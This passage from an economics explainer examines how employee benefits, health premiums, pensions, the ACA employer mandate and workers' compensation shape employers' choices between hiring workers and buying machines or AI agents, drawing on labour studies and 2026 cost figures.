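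The range also depends on the job. In Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, insurance, retirement and legally required payments make up 13 percent of the cost of a worker at the 10th percentile of wages, 20 percent at the median and 19 percent at the 90th. The share is low at the 10th percentile because many of those workers have no coverage. Typical health coverage costs about $7.40 an hour. If a worker at the 10th percentile had it, these payments would come to about $9 of a total hourly cost of nearly $25, or 37 percent. A minimum wage may also stop the employer from recovering much of that through lower wages. Benefits therefore affect the decision most in low-paid jobs with health insurance, which are fairly uncommon.

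### Which costs stop, and when

Some of the expenses in a worker's loaded cost fall as soon as the worker works fewer hours, while others continue even after the job is eliminated.

| Cost | What ends it |
|---|---|
| Hourly wages | Fewer hours |
| Payroll tax | Lower pay, though above the Social Security ceiling only the Medicare part falls |
| Retirement contributions set as a percentage of pay | Lower pay |
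| Workers' compensation premiums | Lower payroll, especially in dangerous jobs |
| Health premium | The end of a covered job |
| Recruitment and training | Nothing, once the firm has spent the money |
| Pensions already earned | Nothing |

Pensions are the easiest benefit to get wrong when comparing a worker with a machine. State and local governments spent $8.22 an hour on defined benefit pensions in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer costs per hour worked for employee benefits*. Contributions to these plans often include money to make up for past underfunding. A city that automates a clerk's job avoids the cost of any further pension the clerk would have earned, but it still owes the pension already earned. Counting the whole contribution as a saving matters less for private employers, which spent only 40 cents an hour on these pensions, except at older companies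 with large pension debts.

### Automating part of every job

Much software takes over only some of a worker's tasks. Whether the employer then saves on benefits depends on how it uses the freed time.

Take an office with ten employees, each with a $60,000 salary and a health plan that costs the employer $14,000. With payroll tax, the ten employees cost $785,900 a year. New software takes over 30 percent of each person's tasks.

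| What the employer does | Salaries saved | Payroll tax saved | Premiums saved | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone on full pay | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cuts everyone's hours and pay by 30 percent | $180,000 | $13,770 | $0 | $193,770 |
| Cuts three jobs and shares out the remaining work | $180,000 | $13,770 | $42,000 | $235,770 |

The software removes the same amount of work in all three cases, but the employer saves on premiums only if it employs fewer people. Software that costs $210,000 a year would pay for itself if the employer eliminated three jobs, but would lose money if the employer kept everyone and cut their hours.

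In the first case the employer may still gain, because its staff can do more. Ten people relieved of 30 percent of their tasks can handle work that used to take about 14. A growing company could therefore avoid hiring four more people and paying their premiums, but a company with steady sales has to cut jobs to save the same amount.

Small employers have less room to do this. If software takes over three-tenths of the work of a shop's only bookkeeper, the shop still pays the full premium. To stop paying it, the shop has to wait until software can do nearly all the work, or give the remaining tasks to someone else.

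In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, a firm saves labour cost in proportion to the tasks it automates. That is accurate for wages and payroll tax, but a firm saves a worker's whole health premium only when it has automated enough tasks to eliminate the job. Premiums therefore give employers a reason to combine the remaining tasks into fewer full-time jobs, even when the software would work just as well with more people on shorter hours.

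### Labour as a quasi-fixed cost

Firms also spend money on workers before those workers produce anything. In 1962 the economist Walter Oi described labour as a quasi-fixed factor of production, meaning that its cost is partly variable, like electricity, and partly an upfront investment, like a machine. The idea goes back to J. M. Clark, who observed in 1923 that a worker's specialised training resembles fixed capital, because nobody can withdraw the investment and use it elsewhere.

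Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, gives the theory in a compact form. Suppose a firm spends *F* to recruit and train someone who will stay for *n* years. Spread over those years at an interest rate *r*, the yearly cost is:

*q* = *F* / [1/(1 + *r*) + 1/(1 + *r*)² + … + 1/(1 + *r*)ⁿ]

The firm hires the worker only if it expects the work to be worth at least the variable cost plus *q*. Once it has spent the money, it keeps the worker as long as the work is worth more than the variable cost alone.

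If recruitment and training cost $10,000 and the worker stays for five years, *q* is about $2,440 a year at 7 percent interest, or $1.27 an hour. If the worker leaves after one year, *q* is $10,700, or $5.57 an hour. An average worker who costs $46.60 an hour to keep therefore costs $47.87 an hour to hire if they stay five years, and $52.17 if they leave after one.

A machine that costs $47 an hour would then be worth buying to fill a vacancy, but not to replace someone already trained for the job. Firms therefore have a reason to automate gradually, as people leave, even without counting severance pay or the effect of dismissals on morale. High turnover makes machines more attractive because the firm repeatedly pays to recruit and train workers.

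Oi's theory predicts that workers whose fixed costs are a large share of their total cost are more likely to keep their jobs in a recession and less likely to leave them in general. He reports that early tests mostly confirmed both predictions. He later concluded that training specific to one firm matters mainly at companies with 1,000 or more employees, since small firms tend to use general-purpose equipment and employ workers with general skills.

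Oi notes that economists usually count benefits as part of the variable cost, but a health premium is only partly variable. An employer can stop paying the premium by ending the job, which it can't do with training costs, but it can't reduce the premium by cutting an hour of work. According to *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, a theory that allows for degrees of fixity is richer than one that simply divides factors into fixed and variable.

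The same reasoning applies to machines after a firm has bought them. The $200,000 machine costs $41.66 for each hour of work it replaces, but about $23 of that is for capital. If the firm could not resell the machine, only the other $19 would count in deciding whether to keep using it. A later cut in payroll tax or health premiums might stop the firm from buying another machine, but would be unlikely to bring back the worker the first one replaced. A firm that pays for AI by the month or by usage can reverse its decision more easily.

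### Other ways to avoid benefits

Benefits make an employee more expensive relative to every alternative, including other human labor such as contractors. Suppose an outside contractor would do the average worker's job for $42 an hour. The firm would then choose a machine only if it cost less than $42 an hour, even though the employee costs $46.60. Benefits would therefore lead the firm to automate only if the machine cost between $38 and $42, assuming wages have not adjusted.

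**Overtime.** A firm that needs more work done can ask its staff to work longer instead of hiring. Federal law requires employers to pay most hourly workers 50 percent extra for hours above 40 a week, but the health premium stays the same. Suppose a new employee would cost $7.40 an hour in health premiums, $1.27 an hour in recruitment and training, and 9 percent of the wage in paid leave. With payroll tax included, overtime is cheaper than hiring for wages below about $20 an hour. At $15, overtime adds $8.07 to the ordinary cost of an hour, and a new employee adds $10.12. At $30, overtime adds $16.15 and a new employee adds $11.58. Long hours also cause fatigue, so a firm can't rely on overtime indefinitely.

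Full-time workers cost $28.80 an hour more than part-time workers in June 2026, but much of that difference exists because they do different jobs. Within leisure and hospitality, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports $27.95 for full-time workers and $17.21 for part-time workers. That gap is only $10.74, and some of it still reflects different jobs, such as hotel manager and waiter. A firm that splits one full-time job into two part-time ones also has to recruit and train two people. The employer mandate gives larger firms another reason to keep hours short.

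**Contractors.** A company that hires an independent contractor owes no payroll tax on the fee and provides no insurance or pension. The contractor owes both halves of payroll tax and may charge more to cover it. Contractors who buy their own health insurance still owe payroll tax on the money they spend on it, about $1,400 on $10,000 of premiums for someone who earns less than the Social Security ceiling. Hiring a contractor can therefore raise the total tax on the same work. The company still saves if the contractor gets insurance through a spouse, goes without it, or lacks the bargaining power to charge for it. However, someone whose work the company closely controls generally counts as an employee, and a company that misclassifies an employee as a contractor can owe back taxes and penalties.

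**Outsourcing.** When a bank hires a cleaning company, the price includes the cost of the cleaners' benefits. The bank saves on benefits only if the cleaning company offers cheaper ones or none. Outsourcing is most attractive to a firm that gives all its employees the same generous health plan, because the premium adds a much larger percentage to a cleaner's wage than to a banker's.

**Offshoring.** An employer that moves a job abroad stops paying for US benefits but takes on the other country's wages, payroll taxes and social insurance, which can be high, as in Sweden. In countries with much lower wages, the wage difference usually matters more than benefits do. If the average US job costs $15 an hour abroad, the employer saves $31.60 an hour, of which US benefits account for at most $8.60.

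### AI agents

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little guidance. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of them in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The average private employer spends about $113 per worker on benefits for an eight-hour day, including paid leave and bonuses. The AI figure is 21 times as large, and more than six times the average worker's total daily cost of $375.

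Agents do not necessarily cost 21 times as much as the benefits they save. OpenAI used the list prices it charges customers, and its own cost of running the agents is probably lower. Its researchers are also very different from average workers. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough estimates of AI researchers' yearly pay, from about $50,000 for postdocs to more than $30 million for the most sought-after people.

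The $2,400 also buys more than one day of work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. Dividing the bill by 5.7 gives $421 for an agent's workday, or about $53 an hour, not far above the $46.89 an hour that an average worker costs. But this divides a median bill by an average running time, and a few heavy users probably raise the average bill above the median. An hour of an agent's running time may also produce far more than an hour of human work, or it may produce nothing usable.

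OpenAI still pays its researchers' salaries and health premiums, so the agents add to its labour costs without removing any, except where the company would otherwise have hired more people. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that many of them see agents as a substitute for additional colleagues.

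The figures are also changing too quickly for any comparison to last. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August, about a quarter of the October figure. Emberson estimates a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The increase comes mostly from researchers using agents more, so it is weak evidence of what any particular task costs.

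### When the AI bill exceeds the payroll

For an OpenAI researcher at the median level of use, agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. If the researcher costs OpenAI less than that a year, the agents cost more than the researcher. The heaviest users' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That would be $5.75 million a year, more than almost any employee earns.

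Other businesses have also found AI more expensive than expected. *What Happens When AI Costs More Than Workers?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the bills as "sky high" when AI has not been the cheaper option.

A company may reasonably pay more for AI than for staff if it wants faster results or work that its staff could not do. It should then compare the AI bill with the value of the additional output, which is difficult to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, wrote in July that AI had credibly begun to speed up AI research but that it was hard to tell by how much. The Rundown AI reports that in November METR found Anthropic was improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

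### Paying for failed attempts

For a firm that wants to replace labour, the cost of a finished task is a more useful measure than the price of an hour of AI. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* explains that this cost depends on the price, the amount of computing and the chance of success, and that a business must also count its employees' time. OpenAI sells AI services, but its list of costs is sensible.

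Suppose a firm first gives a task to an agent, has an employee check the result, and has a person do the task from scratch if the agent failed. The attempt costs *a* for the AI and *h* for the check. With probability *p*, it saves *L*, the cost of having a person do the work. Trying the agent is worthwhile if:

*a* + *h* < *pL*

OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Success also varied by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

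The table applies these success rates to a task that takes an average US worker three hours. Each check takes half an hour and catches every failure. The last column assumes that wages have not adjusted to benefits.

| Success rate | Most the firm could pay for AI per attempt | The same, if workers had no benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $11.65 | $9.50 |
| 46% | $41.01 | $33.44 |
| 79% | $87.14 | $71.06 |

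Benefits raise the amount a firm could pay by 23 percent at every success rate. Improving the success rate from 25 to 46 percent raises that amount by about 250 percent. If some errors got past the check, the firm could afford less in every case.

The 23 percent is also an upper limit, because it includes a share of the health premium as a saving on each three-hour task. The employer keeps paying the whole premium until it has saved enough hours to employ one fewer covered worker.

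## Health insurance: effects on hiring and technology spending

An employer pays about the same health insurance premium for a cleaner as for a manager on the same plan, so the premium adds the largest percentage to the cost of low-paid workers who have coverage. When premiums rise, firms should therefore be most likely to cut these workers or buy machines to replace them.

### What employers pay in 2026

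Family coverage costs an average of $28,303 a year in 2026, 5 percent more than in 2025, according to KFF's *Private Insurance*. Workers pay an average of $7,471 of this, according to KFF's *Workers Now Pay $7,471 on Average Annually for Family Health Coverage* (2026), which leaves $20,832 for the employer. The table compares the employer's share with a low and a high salary. Its 2025 premiums come from KFF's *Employer Health Benefits 2025 Annual Survey* (2025), and the workers' shares for that year come from TechTarget's *Family premiums for employer coverage jump 6% in 2025* (2025).

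| Coverage | Total premium | Worker pays | Employer pays | Share of a $35,000 salary | Share of a $150,000 salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 2025 | $9,325 | $1,440 | $7,885 | 22.5% | 5.3% |
| Family, 2025 | $26,993 | $6,850 | $20,143 | 57.6% | 13.4% |
| Family, 2026 | $28,303 | $7,471 | $20,832 | 59.5% | 13.9% |

For someone who works 1,920 hours a year, the employer's part comes to about $4.10 an hour for single coverage and $10.85 for family coverage. The earlier estimate of $7.40 for the average covered worker falls between the two.

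Suppose the family premium rises by 10 percent and the employer pays its usual share of the increase, $2,083. The combined cost of salary, payroll tax and the premium then rises by 3.6 percent for the $35,000 worker and 1.1 percent for the $150,000 worker. In Becker's *Has the health coverage-employment decoupling moment arrived*, the economist Zack Cooper makes the same point about a mailroom worker and a chief executive, and argues that a premium increase gives the employer less reason to keep the mailroom worker.

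The premium is roughly the same at every salary because medical bills vary little with pay and employers rarely offer better-paid staff a different plan. Min (2024), in *Causes and Consequences of Rising Employer-Sponsored Health Insurance Costs*, also cites a federal tax rule against more generous coverage for highly paid workers.

Family premiums rose by $1,310 this year, and workers paid $621 of that. The employer's part grew by 3.4 percent, slightly less than the 3.7 percent wage growth reported in ABC News' *Workers paying nearly 10% more for family premiums on employer health insurance* (2026). On average, family coverage did not become more expensive for employers relative to wages, but costs vary considerably between companies. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000*, reports that 38 percent of workers are at companies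 where family coverage costs more than $30,000, and 12 percent at companies where it costs more than $36,000.

### Premium increases and jobs

To measure the effect of premiums on jobs, Gao and colleagues studied premium increases that resulted from insurers' losses and had nothing to do with the employer. Comparing firms with expensive and cheap insurance would be a poor way to measure this effect, because a growing company that competes for staff may choose a generous plan and would then have both high premiums and rising employment.

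An insurer that has paid unusually high claims tends to raise prices for all its customers, including firms whose own workers were no sicker than before. It may need the cash, or it may expect claims to stay high. High recent claims also let it charge more without owing refunds, because federal law requires insurers to spend at least 85 percent of large employers' premiums on claims over three years or refund the difference.

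The study covers 2012 to 2019 and combines workers' tax records with the insurance reports that firms must file if their plans have more than 100 participants. It leaves out firms with union-negotiated plans and firms that insure themselves by paying their workers' medical bills directly. The average firm in the sample had 270 workers. When an insurer's ratio of claims to premiums rose by 2.2 percentage points, a typical fluctuation, its customers' premiums went up by 1.5 to 2 percent.

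The evidence supports the method fairly well. Insurers' losses did not predict higher claims by a firm's own workers in later years, as they would have if the losses reflected those workers' poor health. An insurer's losses in other states also raised a firm's premiums. Only about one firm in ten changed insurer in a given year, so most paid the higher price.

Employment fell by 2 to 3 percent for each 10 percent increase in premiums. The main estimate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 5.1 percent. The effect of a 10 percent increase is an extrapolation, because insurers' losses usually changed premiums by only a couple of percent.

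Even the low end is a large response. If health insurance makes up a tenth of labour costs, a 10 percent premium increase raises those costs by only 1 percent. If employment then fell by 2 or 3 percent, *D*, the measure of how strongly employers respond to labour costs, would be 2 or 3, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example of a $30 job. Gao and colleagues advise against inferring *D* this way because workers respond as well. An employer can pass on the increase by deducting more from each paycheck, and some workers may then leave.

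For each 10 percent increase in premiums, the number of people in the health plans, including insured relatives, fell by 7 to 8 percent, so a firm's total premium bill would have risen by only about 2 percent. Far more people gave up coverage than lost their jobs, most likely because workers' own contributions went up.

The fall in employment came mainly from existing workers leaving. The estimated effect on new hiring is smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is a little surprising, since a firm that has already paid to train its workers would normally stop filling vacancies before letting them go. The result would make more sense if some of the departures were voluntary.

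Lower-paid workers fared worse than their better-paid colleagues. The table shows how much more a 10 percent premium increase raised their risks than those of colleagues whose past earnings were one standard deviation higher.

| | Average rate | Additional risk for the lower-paid worker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the firm | 19% | About 1 percentage point |
| Unemployment | 3% | 0.3 to 0.5 points |
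| Part-time work | 9% | About 1.6 points |

Unemployment rose among low-paid workers, which would not have happened if most of them had quit for better jobs. The firms probably pushed some of them out, even if others left by choice.

Employment fell by 3.4 percent at firms where premiums were high relative to wages and by 0.7 percent at the rest. This is weak evidence that the cost of insurance drove the cuts, because a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.21).

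Gao and colleagues reported the same main estimates for employment and technology spending in an early draft as in the paper that the Census Bureau published in September 2023. But the gap in job separations between lower- and higher-paid workers was about half as large in the draft.

### Did firms buy technology instead?

To find out whether firms replaced workers with machines, Gao and colleagues used a telephone survey of business sites from 2011 to 2018. The survey covers firms' budgets for buying, installing and maintaining information technology (IT). For each 1 percent increase in premiums, the IT budget per employee rose by 1 to 2 percent.

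Spending per employee also rises when a firm keeps its budget unchanged and employs fewer people. The percentage change in the total budget is roughly the percentage change in spending per employee minus the percentage fall in employment. The table shows the result for each of the study's four comparisons, using the employment estimate with the same statistical controls as the spending estimate.

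| Firms compared within the same | Rise in IT budget per employee | Part due to fewer employees | Rise in total IT budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.46% | 0.30% | 2.17% |
| Year and industry | 1.90% | 0.27% | 1.62% |
| Year and state | 1.41% | 0.21% | 1.20% |
| Year, state and industry | 0.96% | 0.17% | 0.79% |

A smaller workforce explains only an eighth to a sixth of the increase. This estimate is rough because the technology survey covers a somewhat different set of firms. But Gao and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that total IT budgets rose.

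The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate falls by more than half as the comparison becomes stricter, and the strictest estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 2.1 percent, so the true effect could plausibly be close to zero.

The amounts are at least plausible. The median firm budgeted $3,122 per employee for IT, or about $312,000 for 100 employees. After a 10 percent increase in premiums, a firm of that size would spend roughly $25,000 to $70,000 more a year on IT and employ two or three fewer people. Even if they were low-paid, two or three workers with insurance would cost more than that in total, so the technology could pay for itself if it did their work.

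Higher IT spending does not necessarily mean that technology replaced workers, because an IT budget pays for both payroll software that replaces a clerk and a new laptop for an engineer. Budgets for personal computers, which people mostly use to do their own jobs, rose by 1.1 to 1.9 percent per employee for each 1 percent increase in premiums, almost as much as IT budgets overall. Gao and colleagues describe the new technology as a complement to high-wage workers.

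The occupations of the people who left do not fit automation very well either. Software is best at routine work, so workers in routine occupations should have been the most likely to leave. After accounting for pay, however, the estimate for routine occupations is almost exactly zero. Workers in manual occupations were more likely to leave, even though the office software of the 2010s could not do physical tasks such as cleaning rooms or stocking shelves. Gao and colleagues still describe the departing workers as routine when they summarize their results on technology spending.

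A simpler explanation is that higher health costs led the firms to shift toward fewer, better-paid employees who use more equipment, which raised technology spending. New hires earned about 1.9 percent more after a 10 percent premium increase, although this estimate is only marginally significant.

The data also end before firms could buy AI services that do office work. Firms today have better substitutes for clerical staff than the firms in the study had, so the same premium increase might now lead to more automation, though the study can't show how much more.

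### Mergers among insurers and hospitals

Min studied larger premium increases using 21 mergers between national health insurers from 2003 to 2015. She compared areas where both merging companies already sold insurance with areas that had such a merger later. With one fewer competitor, the remaining insurers raised premiums by 10 percent without improving coverage. Employers responded partly by choosing cheaper plans with fewer doctors and hospitals.

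The employment estimates come from firms with a single location, which usually buy insurance instead of insuring themselves. These firms lost 5.2 percent of their workers without a college education and 2.5 percent of those with one. Middle-income workers without a degree bore most of the losses, because the lowest-paid often have no coverage, so premium increases don't make them more expensive to employ.

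Part of this was jobs moving between employers. Some workers moved to larger firms, and total employment in the affected areas fell by only 1.2 percent. Government spending on unemployment insurance rose by 15 percent. A study that follows only the firms with higher premiums, as Gao and colleagues' does, probably overstates how many jobs the economy loses.

Min also compared the United States with Canada, where the government finances health insurance. From 1999 to 2019, employment among people without a college education fell by 3 percentage points more in the United States. In her model, rising premiums account for 44 percent of that difference. This estimate comes from simulating what would have happened had premiums stayed at their 1999 level, and it deserves less weight than the merger results.

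In the 2024 version of Brot and colleagues' study of hospital mergers, each 1 percent increase in health care prices reduced employment at firms outside the health sector by about 0.4 percent. The additional unemployment was concentrated among people earning $20,000 to $100,000. Axios' *Another casualty of soaring health costs* (2024) also emphasises the effect on middle-income workers.

*The Labor Market Effects of Rising Health Insurance Premiums* (Baicker and Chandra, 2006) estimated the effect of premiums on employment by using malpractice payments, which grew much faster in some states than in others. Larger court awards and settlements for patients raise doctors' costs, which in turn raises premiums. A 10 percent increase in premiums reduced working hours by 2.4 percent, raised the share of workers in part-time jobs by 1.9 percentage points, and reduced the chance that a person had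 a job.

| Study | What raised costs | Estimated effect of a 10 percent increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Insurers' losses | 2 to 3 percent fewer employees |
| Min | Insurer mergers | 5.2 percent fewer employees without a college education, 2.5 percent fewer with one |
| Brot and colleagues | Hospital mergers | About 4 percent fewer employees |
| Baicker and Chandra | Malpractice payments | 1.2 percentage points fewer people in work |

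The figure for Brot and colleagues refers to health care prices and is scaled up from a much smaller change. Min criticises both that study and the one by Gao and colleagues for drawing conclusions from premium increases of only 1 or 2 percent. Still, four different causes of higher premiums all led to fewer jobs, so a flaw in any one method is unlikely to explain the result.

All four measure what happens when an existing benefit becomes more expensive. The results therefore can't be scaled up to estimate how many people would have jobs if employers provided no insurance, because wages would then be higher.

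### Firms that invested less

Higher premiums make workers more expensive relative to machines, but also use up cash that a firm could have spent on machines. Tong (2021) found that higher health care costs led public companies to cut capital spending and research. The cuts were deeper at companies that had difficulty raising money.

For a firm that provides family coverage to 100 workers, a 10 percent premium increase costs about $208,000 a year before tax, roughly the price of two of the $100,000 machines in the earlier example. A firm with easy access to credit can still borrow to buy the machines if they are worth it, but one that depends on its own cash may have to put them off, even though each machine would now save it more. The Swedish payroll tax cut had the reverse effect, leaving firms with more cash to invest.

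Tong's result could be consistent with the increase in IT budgets. A firm might cancel a new warehouse and still spend more on software, which makes up a small part of total investment. Gao and colleagues also studied different companies, mostly smaller, private ones. But the two studies disagree about the importance of access to money. Gao and colleagues found that employment fell by about the same percentage at smaller and larger firms, and took this as a sign that a shortage of cash was not the cause.

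If Tong is right about total investment, health costs could reduce employment and slow the purchase of machines at the same time. Job losses after a premium increase are therefore not by themselves evidence of automation.

Almeida, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Health Insurance Affect Firm Employment and Performance?*, studied the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health coverage and set minimum standards for it. Premiums in company plans rose after the law passed. Companies more exposed to the law reduced the number of workers in their plans, mainly by replacing full-time staff with part-time, temporary and seasonal workers who did not qualify for coverage. Gao and colleagues report that the 2021 version of the study found no change in total employment at public companies.

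The companies' performance did not suffer either. They avoided the cost of insurance by employing people without it, which is often easier than finding a machine to do the job. Gao and colleagues found a large fall in plan participation, which is consistent with this, although the share of part-time workers at the firms they studied did not change overall.

The studies may differ partly in timing. The Affordable Care Act raised costs for many employers at once and gave workers other ways to get insurance, so a company had less reason to fear losing staff to a competitor with lower premiums. When a single firm's insurer raises prices, its workers can leave for competitors whose costs have not changed.

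### The employer mandate

The Affordable Care Act's employer mandate requires an employer with 50 or more full-time-equivalent workers to offer health coverage to at least 95 percent of its full-time staff or risk a penalty. Full-time means averaging at least 30 hours a week. Part-time workers count toward the 50 in proportion to their hours, but the employer does not have to cover them. The insurance must be affordable and pay at least 60 percent of medical costs, as Managed Healthcare Executive's *Higher Financial Burden for Small-Firm Employees in Health Insurance Costs* explains.

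For 2026 the IRS set the penalty for not offering coverage at $3,340 a year for each full-time worker beyond the first 30. The employer owes it if at least one full-time worker gets a tax credit for insurance on a public exchange. If the employer offers coverage that is too expensive or too limited, the penalty is $5,010 for each full-time worker who gets the credit. Coverage counts as affordable in 2026 if the worker pays no more than 9.96 percent of household income for the employer's cheapest plan that covers only the worker.

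Under these rules, a firm that doesn't offer health insurance owes no penalty with 49 full-time workers, but hiring a fiftieth means it can owe 20 × $3,340, or $66,800 a year, on top of the new worker's pay. Businesses cannot deduct the penalty, so a company that pays the 21 percent corporate tax has to earn about $84,600 to cover it. The fifty-first worker adds only $3,340 to the penalty. A machine doesn't count toward the threshold, so a firm with 49 workers has a strong reason to consider one before it hires again.

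For larger firms, the penalty also caps the cost of the mandate. A firm that has no other reason to offer insurance can pay $3,340 per worker instead of the roughly $7,885 that employers typically contribute to single coverage. The penalty is equivalent to about $4,230 of deductible wages, or $2.20 an hour, which is still 12 percent of a $35,000 salary. Employers that spend more than the penalty on insurance do so mainly to attract and keep staff.

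Most firms above the threshold already offered insurance to some of their workers before the mandate, and Min concludes that the mandate had limited effect on whether they offered it. The mandate should most influence firms with close to 50 workers that had no plan.

In *The Employer Penalty, Voluntary Compliance, and the Size Distribution of Firms*, Mulligan (2020) used a survey of 745 small businesses to estimate that between 28,000 and 50,000 businesses nationwide were keeping their workforce below 50 because of the mandate. He estimated that this reduced employment by roughly 250,000 positions, or about 0.2 percent of private-sector jobs. The estimate relies on a small number of firms near the threshold, and some of the lost positions may have reappeared at other companies.

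The 30-hour rule creates a similar jump for individual workers. If an employer with a health plan increases someone's week from 29 to 30 hours, it gains 52 hours of work a year and may have to contribute about $7,900 to single coverage. That is about $150 for each additional hour, on top of wages.

Employers seem to respond to such rules by shortening hours. Gao and colleagues cite Dillender, Heinrich and Houseman (2022), who found that part-time employment increased after the Affordable Care Act. Min found that firms hired more part-time workers when insurer mergers raised their premiums.

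The longest record comes from Hawaii, which since the 1970s has required employers to insure most people who work at least 20 hours a week. Buchmueller, DiNardo and Valletta (2011) compared the state with others from 1979 to 2005. They found no statistically significant fall in wages or in the chance of having a job. The main change they detected was that employers there relied more on people who worked fewer than 20 hours a week.

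## Retirement plans, workers' compensation and unemployment insurance

A firm that replaces a worker with a machine may also avoid paying for a retirement plan, workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. In March 2026 these together cost private employers an average of $2.17 an hour, compared with $3.41 for health insurance. But if the firm lays the worker off, its unemployment insurance rate may rise.

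### What a firm saves on retirement

In a defined contribution plan, such as a 401(k), the employer usually contributes a percentage of the worker's salary. An employer that contributes 5 percent of a $60,000 salary spends $3,000 a year until the job ends. It may get some money back, because workers who leave within a few years often forfeit part of the employer's contributions. But if it lays off a large share of the plan's members, usually a fifth or more, federal rules let those workers keep all of the employer's contributions.

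A defined benefit pension is harder to stop paying for. Suppose a plan pays 1.5 percent of final salary for each year of service. A worker who earns $60,000 after 20 years has earned a pension of $18,000 a year, which the firm owes even if it replaces the worker with a machine. If the worker instead stayed ten more years and finished on $80,000, the pension would be $36,000 a year. Automating now therefore reduces the annual pension by $18,000, of which $12,000 would have come from the ten extra years of service and $6,000 from applying the higher salary to the first 20 years.

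Retirement costs differ far more between private firms and governments than wages do. The table uses December 2025 averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Keeping a Competitive Benefits Package* and the agency's March 2026 figures for office staff.

| Retirement cost per hour worked | Private industry | State and local government |
|---|---|---|
| All workers, December 2025 | $1.55 | $8.69 |
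| Share of total compensation | 3.4% | 13.2% |
| Office and administrative support, March 2026 | $1.04 | $5.43 |

Most of the difference comes from defined benefit pensions. About 90 percent of public employers and 20 percent of companies offer them, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *Employee Benefits Survey* (2026). A government that automated an office job would still pay some of the $5.43.

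Unlike health premiums, employers' retirement contributions in private industry are largest relative to wages for well-paid workers. In March 2026 they equalled 0.7 percent of the wage at the 10th percentile, 3.4 percent at the median and 7 percent at the 90th percentile.

### Old pension debts

A pension plan has a deficit when it holds too little money to pay the pensions that workers have earned. Federal law requires the employer to make up the deficit over several years, and the amount it owes does not depend on how many people it still employs.

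Suppose a manufacturer with 100 workers must pay $1 million a year toward an old pension deficit. Its accounts might show this as $10,000 per worker. If it automates 20 jobs, it still pays $1 million, or $12,500 for each of the remaining 80 workers. A manager who counted $10,000 per job as a saving could buy machines that lose the company money. The company can pay an insurer to take over the pensions, but the insurer will charge roughly what the pensions are worth.

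Pension debts could even slow automation by using up cash that a firm would have spent on machines. Rauh (2004), in *Pensions, corporate finance, and public policy*, tested this using the rules for how much a company must pay into an underfunded plan. The required payment rises sharply once funding falls below certain levels, so companies with similar prospects can owe very different amounts. Rauh found that companies invested less when they had to contribute more, especially if they had poor credit ratings or other difficulty borrowing. He published the result in the *Journal of Finance* in 2006.

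Bakke and Whited (2012), in *Threshold Events and Identification*, re-examined Rauh's evidence that required pension contributions reduce investment and traced the result to a small group of companies with very large deficits. These companies differed from the rest in many ways, so something other than pension contributions may have reduced their investment. When Bakke and Whited compared only companies close to the funding thresholds, required contributions affected hiring and research spending but not capital investment. This makes it doubtful that a typical company buys fewer machines because of its pension debts. Rauh also found some evidence that competitors without such pensions made part of the investment that the indebted companies could not, so an industry as a whole may lose less investment than its indebted companies do.

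A company with a large pension deficit is not always short of cash. *How does the Funding Status of Defined Benefit Pension Plans Affect Investment* gives the example of Caterpillar, a maker of construction machinery. Its pension deficit grew by $2.5 billion from 2010 to 2011, while its investment grew by $8.38 billion and it held $3.1 billion in cash. Companies can also find the money for pension contributions elsewhere. Large British companies that paid more into their pension plans paid much lower dividends, according to *Pension funding constraints and corporate expenditures*.

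These studies measure total investment, which includes buildings and vehicles as well as machines that replace people. No study appears to directly link the cost of retirement plans to automation.

### How workers' compensation is priced

Insurers charge for workers' compensation as a rate per $100 of payroll. The rate depends on the type of work, so an employer pays far more to insure a roofer than an office manager on the same salary. Most employers' premiums also depend on their own injury record:

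premium = (payroll / 100) × rate × adjustment

In simplified form, the adjustment is:

1 + *Z* × (*A* − *X*) / *X*

Here *A* is the cost of the firm's own claims in recent years, and *X* is the cost the insurer expects from a firm of that size doing the same kind of work. *Z* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for big firms, because one accident can distort a small firm's record. A firm whose claims are 60 percent higher than expected, with a *Z* of 0.5, pays 1.3 times the normal premium.

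Ohio, where a state agency insures most employers, publishes its rates. The table's rates for private employers took effect in July 2026 and come from the Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation's *Base Rates* (2026). The library rate comes from the Ohio Administrative Code's *Base Rates for Public Employer Taxing Districts* (2025). None of these rates includes the adjustment for an employer's own claims.

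| Type of work | Rate per $100 of payroll | Yearly premium on a $60,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| Roofing | $5.77 | $3,463 |
| Construction management | $0.59 | $356 |
| Public libraries, all staff | $0.27 | $160 |

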